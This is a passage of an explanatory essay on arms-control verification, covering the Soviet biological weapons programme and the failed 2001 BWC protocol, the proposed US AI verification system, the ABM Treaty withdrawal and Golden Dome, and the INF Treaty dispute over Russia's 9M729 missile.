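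Gorbachev agreed to let foreign experts in, and in January 1991 an American and British team visited four Biopreparat sites, where it saw facilities that made little sense for civilian work. The hosts denied there was a weapons programme. That December, Soviet experts toured former weapons sites in the United States. One of them was Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, who moved to the United States in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek. He later wrote that the tour showed the American programme had ended.

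Pasechnik and Alibek both said that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons programme, and the Russian government acknowledged past offensive work in a 1992 declaration under the convention. Defectors can exaggerate, and historians treat some of Alibek's claims with caution.

### Visits that stopped at the military gates

In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain issued a joint statement in Moscow, in which Russia said it had ended offensive research, dismantled experimental production lines and halved the number of people in its military biological programmes. The three governments agreed to allow visits to one another's non-military biological sites, and later to military ones on a reciprocal basis. Working groups would examine, among other matters, whether any site had equipment or spare capacity that did not fit its stated purpose.

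British and American officials visited four Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1999), the British parliamentary record. In early 1994, Russian experts in turn visited American plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The three governments then failed to agree on rules for entering military laboratories, and the process gradually ended in the mid-1990s. No foreign inspector entered the three main Russian military institutes.

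Russia argued that inspections had to be mutual. It said that visits only to Russia would treat it as a defeated power, and its officials said they had suspicions of their own about Western plants. The Americans and British held that the two sides were not in the same position, since only Russia had admitted to breaking the convention. Both arguments had some force, but reciprocity also let the Russian military delay access to its own sites by making demands about Western ones. The public could not judge who was being reasonable, because the agreement let the governments exchange information only in confidence (Hansard, 1994).

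Leitenberg and Zilinskas end their book by warning that Russia's Defence Ministry retains a "residual ability" to protect and maintain the offensive programme, though they could not say how large it was. Theriot quotes the warning in a review for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*.

### Why Moscow cheated

Soviet officials may have believed that the United States was cheating too. Leitenberg and Zilinskas trace part of this belief to American intelligence, which spread false stories that a US programme had secretly continued after 1969. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports their view that Soviet officials expanded production of an anthrax weapon at least partly because they mistakenly believed the Americans were doing the same. This belief could explain why the programme grew so large, but not why it existed, because Soviet work on biological weapons began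 four decades before Nixon's announcement. Soviet planners may also have found it easy to imagine a hidden American programme because they were running one themselves.

Other motives came from inside the Soviet system. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who opposed genetics with Stalin's support, had held back the field in the Soviet Union for decades. In the early 1970s leading biologists told the party leadership that the country was falling behind in a field with military uses. Weapons money helped them rebuild it by paying for laboratories, and gave the armed forces a new branch of research. By the time Gorbachev wanted to reduce the programme, tens of thousands of jobs depended on it, and its managers resisted. This explanation fits the later years best, when the programme continued after political leaders had begun to see it as a liability.

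The low risk of detection made the Soviet programme possible. Around fifteen years passed between the founding of Biopreparat and Pasechnik's defection, and even the deaths at Sverdlovsk brought no penalty. The United States and Britain faced no inspectors either, but there is no good evidence that either secretly kept an offensive programme. A government also needs a reason to cheat. The convention may even have given the Soviet Union one more, since a state that cheats while its rivals disarm gains a monopoly on the weapons.

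The exposure of the programme didn't end the convention. Under treaty law a breach this serious would have allowed other parties to suspend their obligations towards Moscow, but none wanted biological weapons back. A weapons limit that demands more sacrifice from its parties would probably not have survived such a discovery so easily.

### The protocol of 2001

The Soviet case persuaded many governments that the convention needed inspectors. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in Geneva in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete text. Under it, states would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new international organisation would visit some of these sites and ask for clarification where a declaration looked odd. A state that suspected another of a breach could request an on-site investigation.

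On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said that further drafting could not repair it. The United States argued that the visits would seldom catch violators, because legitimate and illegitimate work look so alike and a guilty state could leave its secret sites off the list. It also argued that a government that passed a visit might cite the result as proof of innocence. Its other objection, shared by the American drug industry, was that visits would expose companies' trade secrets, and it feared they would also reveal honest states' defences against biological attack.

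Supporters of the protocol wanted to make cheating harder to hide, by forcing a state to keep its declarations, staff and buildings consistent with a cover story for years. They also wanted a legal way to get onto a suspicious site quickly. They didn't claim that the protocol could detect every violation. The Sverdlovsk outbreak supports their case for quick access. Researchers established its source more than a decade later with incomplete records, and a team with a right of entry in 1979 could have done so much sooner. The 1991 visits to Biopreparat offer evidence for both sides. The visitors saw enough to deepen their suspicions, but they had a defector's account to guide them and still got no confession.

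In 2001 the United States was itself carrying out several undisclosed projects to improve its defences against biological weapons, and a chapter by SIPRI noted doubts about whether they were legal under the convention. Critics suspected that Washington wanted to keep inspectors away from them. Arms Control Wonk's *1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* pointed out that the United States had blocked the protocol that might have shown whether Russia was keeping an offensive programme, and was now accusing Russia of keeping one. Other governments also objected to Tóth's text, but the American refusal meant they did not have to defend their objections.

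### Accusations without a referee

The accusations have continued in both directions. The United States faulted Russia, China and North Korea over their biological weapons commitments in a compliance report, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. According to The Washington Times (2025), the State Department added in its April 2025 report that nobody had verified that China had dismantled an offensive programme that ran from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s. China denies ever having had such a programme.

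Russia accuses the United States of running military biological work in Ukraine and other countries. In 2022 it became the first state to bring a formal complaint to the Security Council under the convention. Only Russia and China voted for the investigation Russia proposed. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

In June 2026 the US director of national intelligence released material on American funding for more than 120 biological laboratories in over 30 countries, some of which study dangerous pathogens, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*. Funding pathogen research is not evidence of a weapons programme, though a commentator in *US’ Biolab Network Used to Target Enemies Worldwide* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, took the release as confirmation of everything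 the Russian military had said. Washington has long paid for laboratories in former Soviet states to secure dangerous samples and detect outbreaks, which the convention permits. Because legality under the convention depends on purpose, a hostile government can describe such a laboratory as a weapons site, and the convention has no inspectors to settle the matter.

Russia has supported some forms of checking. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called for a mechanism under the convention to assess scientific advances and examine related research, Sputnik reported. A month later Russia and 17 other states asked the UN secretary-general to review the separate procedure for investigating alleged use of chemical and biological weapons, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). A review could modernise that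 procedure or give governments that dislike its findings more control over it.

### The AI proposal and the working group

In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention and put verification on the agenda for the first time in two decades. Russia's accusations that year helped revive the subject, according to the Arms Control Association (2024).

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised diplomats because the United States had opposed verification mechanisms for more than twenty years. Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, saw it as an opportunity worth taking.

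The United States did little to follow up. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a researcher who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, notes that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that the White House published no plan. The United States submitted no working paper to the December meetings in Geneva and held a lunchtime event instead. There, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their yearly declarations, flag worrying research and improve the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification only in the last paragraph of his remarks and did not connect it to AI. The speakers avoided questions about how anyone would test such a system or keep other states' trust in it.

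According to the Georgetown Security Studies Review, AI could sort through declarations, publications and trade records much faster than human analysts. But when violations are rare, many of the laboratories it flags could be innocent. Suppose that 5,000 laboratories submit data and five of them are doing forbidden work. A system that flags 80% of the guilty and only 5% of the innocent will pick out four guilty laboratories and about 250 innocent ones. Cutting the false alarms to 1% still leaves about 50 innocent laboratories on the list. Someone would then have to visit the flagged laboratories, and the convention gives nobody the right to do so. A laboratory that a state conceals altogether will not appear in the data.

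The working group has made more headway than the AI plan. It decides by consensus, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two states that have objected in recent sessions. In December 2025 Russia blocked the agenda of the parties' annual meeting, which broke up after one day. But by the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed or provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That included almost all of the passage on what future talks about verification might cover. An earlier draft proposed a new group to develop verification measures, possibly binding ones. Even if every state accepts the report, inspections will still be left to later negotiations.

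The agreed passages bind nobody until the whole report is adopted. Delegates remain divided over transfers of biological materials and technology, which NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes as deeply contested. Some states want easier access for peaceful purposes, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that could contribute to weapons. The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal the process "risks imploding". A few individual delegates have begun to ask openly whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans only the use of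 such weapons.

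## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the US withdrawal, 1972–2002

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty openly, whereas the Soviet Union had secretly broken the biological weapons ban while remaining a party to it. The United States gave Russia the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The treaty had barred almost all defenses against each other's long-range missiles. Relations between Washington and Moscow were better at the time of the withdrawal than they had been for years.

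### Why a shield can lead to more warheads

In the 1960s the Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to build an American system, Nike-X. Few people in the US government expected it to stop an all-out attack. The Joint Chiefs argued that saving some lives and some of the retaliatory force would justify the cost, according to a summary by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, disagreed. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he predicted that an American defence would force the Soviet Union to add offensive weapons, so a nuclear war would do about as much damage as before.

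McNamara made the same case to Premier Alexei Kosygin over lunch at the Glassboro summit in June 1967. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". Soviet leaders at the time tended to see interceptors as harmless because they protect people. Three months later, McNamara announced a light American system meant mainly to defend against China. In the same speech, he warned that a heavy system would set off an "action-reaction phenomenon" (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967).

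Suppose a government thinks it can deter its rival if 200 of its warheads would reach their targets after the rival had struck first, and it expects a quarter of its warheads to survive such a strike. It needs enough surviving warheads to cover those 200 plus the number the rival's interceptors would stop, so its arsenal must be four times that total. If each interceptor stops one warhead, the results are as follows.

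| Rival's interceptors | Warheads that must survive | Arsenal needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 800 |
| 100 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 200 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 4,800 |

The other side needs four more warheads for each interceptor, because only one in four would survive a first strike. Cautious planners will also assume that the interceptors work. If 100 interceptors stop only 50 warheads, an arsenal of 1,200 still delivers 250 after a first strike, which leaves the defender worse off than before it built the interceptors.

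Limits on offensive weapons become harder to accept for the same reason. Suppose a government expects a quarter of its warheads to survive a first strike, and the attacker has 100 interceptors that can each stop one warhead. The government could not agree to a cap of 800 warheads, since 200 would survive and only 100 would get through. At a cap of 400, none would get through. The interceptors also look more useful to a state that attacks first, because they could stop half of a retaliation by 200 warheads but only an eighth of a full attack by 800. The government facing them may therefore see them as preparation for a first strike.

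The United States had itself reacted to the defences around Moscow. The Federation of American Scientists reports that American planners assigned more than 100 land-based missiles, plus some from submarines, to destroy Soviet interceptors and radars, with an estimated total of about 130 warheads. The Soviet system had fewer than 100 interceptors. Kristensen, McKinzie and Norris write in *The Protection Paradox* that the Soviet system also spurred the United States to develop decoys and missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a separate target (MIRVs). MIRVs, which also appealed to the Pentagon as a cheap way to cover more targets, vastly increased the American stockpile.

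The economics were less clear. A declassified American memorandum in the National Security Archive notes that earlier studies had put the cost of a defence at two to ten times what the Soviet Union would spend to overcome it. Newer estimates put the two costs at about the same. On the newer figures, a defender could keep up, but both sides would still spend a great deal without changing the balance between them.

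### The terms of 1972 and 1974

The preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) adopts McNamara's reasoning, describing limits on defences as "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". Each party promised not to defend its whole territory or lay the groundwork for doing so. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A July 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and shut the site down in 1976, according to FAS.

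Other articles guarded against a sudden expansion. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A large radar deep inside the country could guide interceptors, but it takes years to build, so the other side would notice an illegal one well before a national defence was ready. The parties relied on satellites to check compliance, promised not to interfere with them, and set up a consultative commission for disputes.

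The treaty was to last indefinitely. It restricted defences against long-range missiles but not those against short- and medium-range missiles. This later caused trouble because no clear technical line separates the two kinds of defence.

### A radar in the wrong place

In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. According to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report in the CIA's files, it stood more than 450 miles from the nearest border, the one with Mongolia, and pointed north-east across Soviet territory. Some experts believed it could help defend Soviet missile fields. The usual explanation now is that the Soviets chose the site to reduce costs, since a lawful site in the far north-east would have meant building on remote permafrost.

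Moscow maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space. But Vitaly Katayev, an arms specialist on the Communist Party's central staff, conceded in an internal note of December 1986 that the antenna faced a direction that Article VI did not allow (National Security Archive). Soviet officials also complained about a new American radar at Thule in Greenland (*Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, National Security Archive). Washington defended Thule as a permitted modernisation of an older radar on the same site.

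The Reagan administration could have treated the Krasnoyarsk radar as grounds for ending the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reports that in 1988, after a Geneva meeting broke up over the issue, the administration threatened to declare a "material breach" and said new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood. Privately, American officials discussed ways for Moscow to recover some of its investment, such as a space facility on the site (the Office of the Historian's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*).

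In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev promised to dismantle the radar without conditions. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", had openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that the Soviets began demolishing it in May 1990 to clear the way for a treaty cutting long-range weapons.

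Linkage worked here because Gorbachev wanted the next treaty more than the radar. Washington also had much better evidence about the radar than about Soviet biological weapons, because the radar building was 30 storeys high and could not be hidden from satellites.

### Losing support in Washington

The United States was meanwhile stretching the meaning of the treaty. Article V seemed to forbid testing the space-based defences that President Ronald Reagan had proposed in 1983. In October 1985 the administration announced a "broad interpretation". Its lawyers argued that Article V covered only the technology of 1972, because the treaty defined an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. An agreed statement attached to the treaty called for discussions if either side created systems using "other physical principles", such as lasers. Under the broad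 interpretation, this statement restricted only the deployment of such systems, so each side could develop and test them.

Opponents replied that the word "currently" showed that the list only gave examples, and that the term "ABM system" covered anything built to counter long-range missiles. Senator Sam Nunn studied the record of the 1972 ratification debate and concluded that the Senate had approved the treaty on the narrow reading. The administration kept its tests within that reading while insisting that the broad reading was correct, and President Bill Clinton's administration dropped the broad reading in 1993.

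Clinton wanted to keep the treaty and also build defences against shorter-range missiles. After years of talks, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed a set of agreements in New York in September 1997. These recognised the four former Soviet states as parties to the treaty and tried to clarify which missile defences it restricted, which the 1972 text had left vague. A system with interceptors no faster than 3 kilometres a second would be lawful if nobody tested it against targets that flew faster than 5 kilometres a second or further than 3,500 kilometres. The same testing limits would apply to systems with faster interceptors, but the parties did not settle whether those systems were lawful. Many Republican senators believed the treaty had lapsed with the Soviet Union and saw the agreements as new restrictions, and Clinton never submitted them for Senate approval.

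Events in 1998 strengthened the treaty's opponents. American intelligence had estimated in 1995 that no new country would be able to hit the mainland United States with a missile for 15 years. In July 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, concluded that North Korea or Iran could do so within about five years of deciding to, perhaps with little warning. Six weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The rocket failed to put a satellite into orbit, but American analysts had not expected it to have a third stage. In 1999 Congress made it US policy to deploy a national defence against limited missile attacks "as soon as is technologically possible", after the Senate had passed its version by 97 votes to 3.

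North Korea did not test an intercontinental-range missile until 2017, so the commission's warning was early, but it still changed the debate over the ABM Treaty. The treaty was based on the assumption that the danger to each party came from the other, and much of Congress was now more worried about countries that had never signed it.

### An exit between friends

Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor. President George W. Bush came to office wanting to leave the treaty and tried to persuade Russia to leave it jointly with the United States. President Vladimir Putin refused but offered changes. SpaceWar's *Putin Wants To Modify ABM Treaty* (2001) quotes him telling the Financial Times, "We were prepared for certain modifications". Permission for a small missile defense site in Alaska would probably not have satisfied the Bush administration, which also wanted to test sea-based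 and airborne systems.

On 13 December 2001 Bush gave notice of US withdrawal from the treaty. In the formal note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States cited as "extraordinary events" the spread of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles to other states and groups. It did not accuse Russia of anything, and described the relationship as "cooperative rather than adversarial". Bush linked the decision to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which were carried out with hijacked airliners, not missiles.

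Putin (2001), in *Response to the U.S. decision to withdraw from the ABM treaty*, called the decision a mistake. He said it did not threaten Russia, which could penetrate missile defences, and proposed that each country cut to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads. The White House welcomed his answer the same day in *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001). Others in Moscow were angrier. The chief of the general staff, Anatoly Kvashnin, warned of "a new spiral in the arms race", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *US arms move could spark political fallout for Putin*. Since September, Putin had overruled conservative officers to support the American campaign against terrorism, and he had gained little in return that he could show them.

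The US withdrawal shows that a state can leave a major arms treaty without any crisis with its partner. Good relations may have made this exit easier, because Washington could expect Putin to put the wider relationship first. The balance of power also mattered, because Russia in 2001 could not afford to match an American missile defence and had few ways to penalise the United States for leaving. By then the treaty restrained the United States much more than Russia, and its withdrawal clause allowed the United States to leave lawfully.

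The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002 with little protest. *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (Boese, 2002) reports that Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, dismissed the American defences as "virtual". In Washington, Senator Jack Reed objected that technologies the treaty would have banned were still years away. The treaty would have allowed the six silos the Pentagon was about to build in Alaska if they were used only for testing. Thirty-one members of the House of Representatives sued Bush for acting without Congress, and a federal court dismissed the case that December.

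### START II and the Moscow Treaty

Russia had tried to protect the ABM Treaty by linking it to START II. That treaty, which the two countries signed in 1993, would have limited each side to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs). Missiles of this kind are tempting targets because one or two attacking warheads can destroy ten. Many Russian politicians thought START II was unfair because Russia kept more of its warheads on these missiles than the United States did, and would have had to build many expensive single-warhead missiles to stay level.

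Russia eventually used START II to try to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty. When it ratified START II in May 2000, it made the treaty's entry into force depend on American approval of the 1997 agreements, and reserved the right to leave if the United States left the ABM Treaty. The threat failed because the Bush administration no longer cared much about START II. On 14 June 2002, a day after the American exit, Russia declared that it was no longer obliged to respect START II's aims. *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* (Boese, 2002) calls this "more symbolic than substantive", since the treaty had never taken effect. But it did let Russia extend the life of its old MIRVed missiles, a cheap way to maintain the size of its arsenal.

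By then Bush and Putin had signed a replacement, the Moscow Treaty of 24 May 2002. Its text, printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents as *Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reductions* (2002), takes up barely a page. It limited each side to 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads by 31 December 2012 and let each decide how to structure its forces. The treaty was due to expire that same day, so it did not require either side to stay under the limit afterward.

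The new treaty had no inspections of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, the parties would rely on the inspections under START I, the 1991 treaty, which expired in 2009. Washington also wanted to be able to put warheads back on its missiles if conditions changed. The Russian parliament said in a statement, quoted by the STAR Site (2002), that the new treaty would "limit the damage" from the American withdrawal.

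### Did an arms race follow?

Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, wrote as the withdrawal took effect that it would not cause an arms race with Russia (reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002)). For more than a decade, warhead numbers were consistent with his prediction. START I had allowed each side 6,000 warheads, and by 2018 both had met New START's limit of 1,550, although the two treaties counted warheads differently.

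Critics of the withdrawal point to Putin's speech of 1 March 2018, in which he presented a heavy missile, a manoeuvring hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. He described them as Russia's answer to American missile defences and blamed the withdrawal of 2002. *Missile Defense and the Offense-Defense Relationship*, a paper from the Deep Cuts arms control project, adds that Russia has been reluctant to agree to further cuts while missile defences remain unlimited.

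Defenders of the withdrawal can answer that Russia had to replace ageing Soviet missiles anyway, and that Putin had an incentive to blame Washington for an expensive programme. Some of the work also predates the withdrawal. Soviet engineers were developing a hypersonic glider in the 1980s, when the treaty was in force, although they too were responding to American plans for missile defence.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. There was no race in numbers, but Russia did build new kinds of weapons suited to evading a shield. The original theory also hasn't been fully tested, because the United States built only 44 interceptors to defend its territory, 40 in Alaska and four in California, with North Korea as the main concern (Fetter and Sankaran, 2022, *Defending the United States*). Even if every interceptor hit, they would stop only 44 of Russia's roughly 1,500 deployed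 warheads. Under McNamara's argument, a defense this small would provoke only a modest response.

Countries with small nuclear arsenals are more sensitive to an adversary's missile defences. Britain and France have worried about Moscow's defences far more than the United States has, according to *Missile Defense and the Offense-Defense Relationship*. France introduced improved warheads, and Britain planned to raise the ceiling on its stockpile. Concern about US missile defences may likewise explain part of China's nuclear growth.

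### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger defence, now called Golden Dome. *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), the order as published in the Federal Register, recalls the 2002 withdrawal and criticises American policy since then for addressing only rogue states and accidental launches. The new system should also stop attacks from "peer" and "near-peer" adversaries, meaning Russia and China. It should include interceptors in orbit, and Article V of the ABM Treaty would have banned even testing these. The order also promises to guarantee that the United States can retaliate, an ability that Russia and China fear losing themselves.

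General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described a narrower first aim in September 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the Pentagon intends to link existing systems by 2028 to defend against an attack by a rogue state or a surprise strike on American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the orbiting interceptors, and flight tests will start in 2027.

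In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, the physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack, which they say could involve hundreds or thousands of missiles or warheads, along with decoys. Even an unauthorised launch from one Russian submarine could send about 100 warheads. Orbiting interceptors circle the Earth, so only a few are near any launch site at a given moment. To stop one more missile fired from the same place, the defender must therefore add many interceptors around the globe.

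Funding is also uncertain. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that fully carried out Trump's order. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025. For 2027, the Pentagon requested about $17.5 billion, nearly all of it outside the normal budget. In November 2026, Senate appropriators proposed just under $10 billion instead and demanded an independent cost estimate, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The White House has also asked for permission to spend $5 billion more under stopgap funding, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* (2026).

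Missiles take many years to develop, so planners in Moscow and Beijing have to prepare now for whatever defences the United States may have in 2035. They know little about the design of those defences. The Pentagon has refused even the CBO's requests for briefings, and no treaty now limits what the United States can build. Advocates of a larger shield argue that restraint gains nothing because Russia and China are expanding or modernising their forces anyway, but some of that buildup may be preparation for the shield.

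## The INF Treaty: an alleged Russian violation and China's missiles, 1987–2019

When the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019, it accused Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned. It had made no accusation against Russia when it left the ABM Treaty in 2002. President Donald Trump had also cited China as a reason to leave the INF Treaty, because China had never signed it and was building missiles of the same class.

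### A ban on a whole class of missiles

In the second half of the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile whose three warheads could reach most of Western Europe but not the United States. Some Europeans doubted that an American president would "trade New York for Bonn". The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes how NATO decided in December 1979 to station 572 American missiles in five European countries while offering Moscow talks. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed that neither side should have any such missiles anywhere in the world. At the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered to remove them from Europe and keep 33 SS-20s in Asia, and in 1987 he gave those up too.

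Under the treaty signed that December, neither country could possess, produce or flight-test a ground-launched ballistic or cruise missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead it carried. Missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft were exempt. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The last of 654 SS-20s was destroyed in May 1991, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 2019). China gave up nothing and still benefited, because the ban also removed those Soviet missiles from Asia.

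The two countries exchanged detailed data on their missiles and could at first conduct up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at listed sites. Each also kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories. A joint body, the Special Verification Commission, met 26 times in 13 years, according to the US State Department, and spent its early meetings on the details of inspection.

The ban had no end date, but the inspections stopped in May 2001, as the treaty provided. After that, each side relied on satellites and other intelligence. Further inspections might not have prevented the later dispute, since they covered only listed sites, and inspectors cannot tell how far a missile flies by looking at it in storage.

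### How two lawful tests can reveal an unlawful missile

The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it would cover if it flew until its fuel ran out, so the range could be longer than any flight anyone had observed. If one missile of a type had a banned range, every missile of that type was illegal.

The treaty exempted naval and air-launched missiles, so it let engineers test them on land, but only from a fixed launcher that was used solely for testing and looked different from a combat launcher. According to the United States, Russia used this exemption to hide a ground-launched missile called the 9M729.

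| Flight | What it shows | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Well over 500 km, from a fixed test launcher | The missile has a range in the banned band | It is meant for a ship or an aircraft |
| Under 500 km, from a mobile launcher | Soldiers can fire the missile from a vehicle | It cannot fly any further |

Neither explanation works if the same missile made both flights, because the long flight shows that it can travel beyond 500 kilometres and the short one shows that it is a ground-launched weapon. Each flight could look lawful on its own, so the American case depends on proving that both flights used the same missile.

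In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Coats told reporters in November 2018 that Russia had probably begun developing the missile by the mid-2000s and had finished a full programme of test flights from both kinds of launcher by 2015. The design bureau, Novator, was also developing similar missiles that the treaty allowed, and tested them at the same site. Coats believed that Russia had counted on those programmes to conceal the violation.

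The two-part pattern also helps explain why the accusation took so long. American intelligence noticed the tests in 2008. Rose Gottemoeller, an under secretary of state, later told Congress that officials at first had no reason to assume the missile was ground-launched, since Russia might have been developing a lawful one for ships or aircraft. The Obama administration raised the matter with Moscow in May 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014. Some senators suspected that it had kept quiet to protect New START's ratification. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests a less political reason, that the evidence was less straightforward than many accounts had assumed.

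The United States told Russia the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and the Russian designation of the launcher vehicle. It did not publish the distances, the flight data or the evidence that both kinds of launcher had fired the same missile. Coats suspected that Russia kept asking for more information to learn how the Americans had detected the flights. But because of the secrecy, outsiders, and at first some allies, had to take the central claim on trust. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general said only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment". NATO foreign ministers endorsed the American finding that December.

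### Russia's denial and the canister

For years Russia said it did not know which missile the Americans meant. On 29 November 2017 Christopher Ford, a White House official, publicly named the 9M729, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. Russia then acknowledged the missile but denied that its range was banned. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov described it as an upgraded missile for the Iskander, a short-range system. He said it had flown less than 480 kilometres when Russia fired it to its maximum range in September 2017.

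That answer dealt with only half of the accusation. A short flight in 2017 is consistent with the American account, and Coats said that Russia had refused to answer questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher. One possible innocent explanation was that Russia had been testing a naval missile from land. In 2014 a Russian article quoted a defence ministry source who said that a naval cruise missile had flown 2,600 kilometres from a land platform the year before. The Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that Russian officials had offered this explanation in their meetings with the Americans.

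In Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate its range if the United States would show that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting equipment. Eight days later the Russian military showed the missile's canister to foreign attachés and journalists. The military said the missile was slightly longer than an older, permitted one because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system, but had no greater range.

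No NATO officials attended, and they had a good technical reason not to. A closed tube does not reveal how much fuel the missile inside can hold. A demonstration flight would also have proved little, because a partly fuelled missile does not fly its full range. A joint examination of the fuel tank and engine could have revealed more, but neither government seems to have pressed for one.

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said in October 2025 that Russia had been firing 9M729s at Ukrainian targets, and a Ukrainian official told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine has an interest in making this accusation, and Russia could have modified the missile after 2019, but a flight that long would be very hard to reconcile with a maximum range under 480 kilometres.

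### Russia's counter-charges

Russia in turn accused the United States of three violations. One concerned the rockets the Pentagon uses as targets in missile defence tests. Some flew about 1,000 kilometres on motors from retired Minuteman missiles. The United States made a strong case that the treaty applied to missiles a country had tested or deployed to deliver weapons, that these rockets had never carried a warhead, and that the treaty allowed old booster stages to be used for research.

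Russia's charge about armed drones was closer to the treaty's wording, which defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies by aerodynamic lift. The United States answered that a drone has a remote pilot, releases its weapons and returns, whereas a cruise missile is destroyed in its attack. The negotiators of 1987 were plainly not thinking of such aircraft, and the two governments could have clarified the text if they had been on better terms.

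Russia's most serious charge was about launchers. In May 2016 the United States opened Aegis Ashore, a missile defence site in Romania, and was building another in Poland. Both use a version of the Mk-41, the launcher American warships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia argued that a Mk-41 on land was therefore a launcher for banned missiles. The United States replied that the land version lacked the software and fire-control equipment for Tomahawks, and that the treaty covered a launcher only if it had launched a ground-launched missile.

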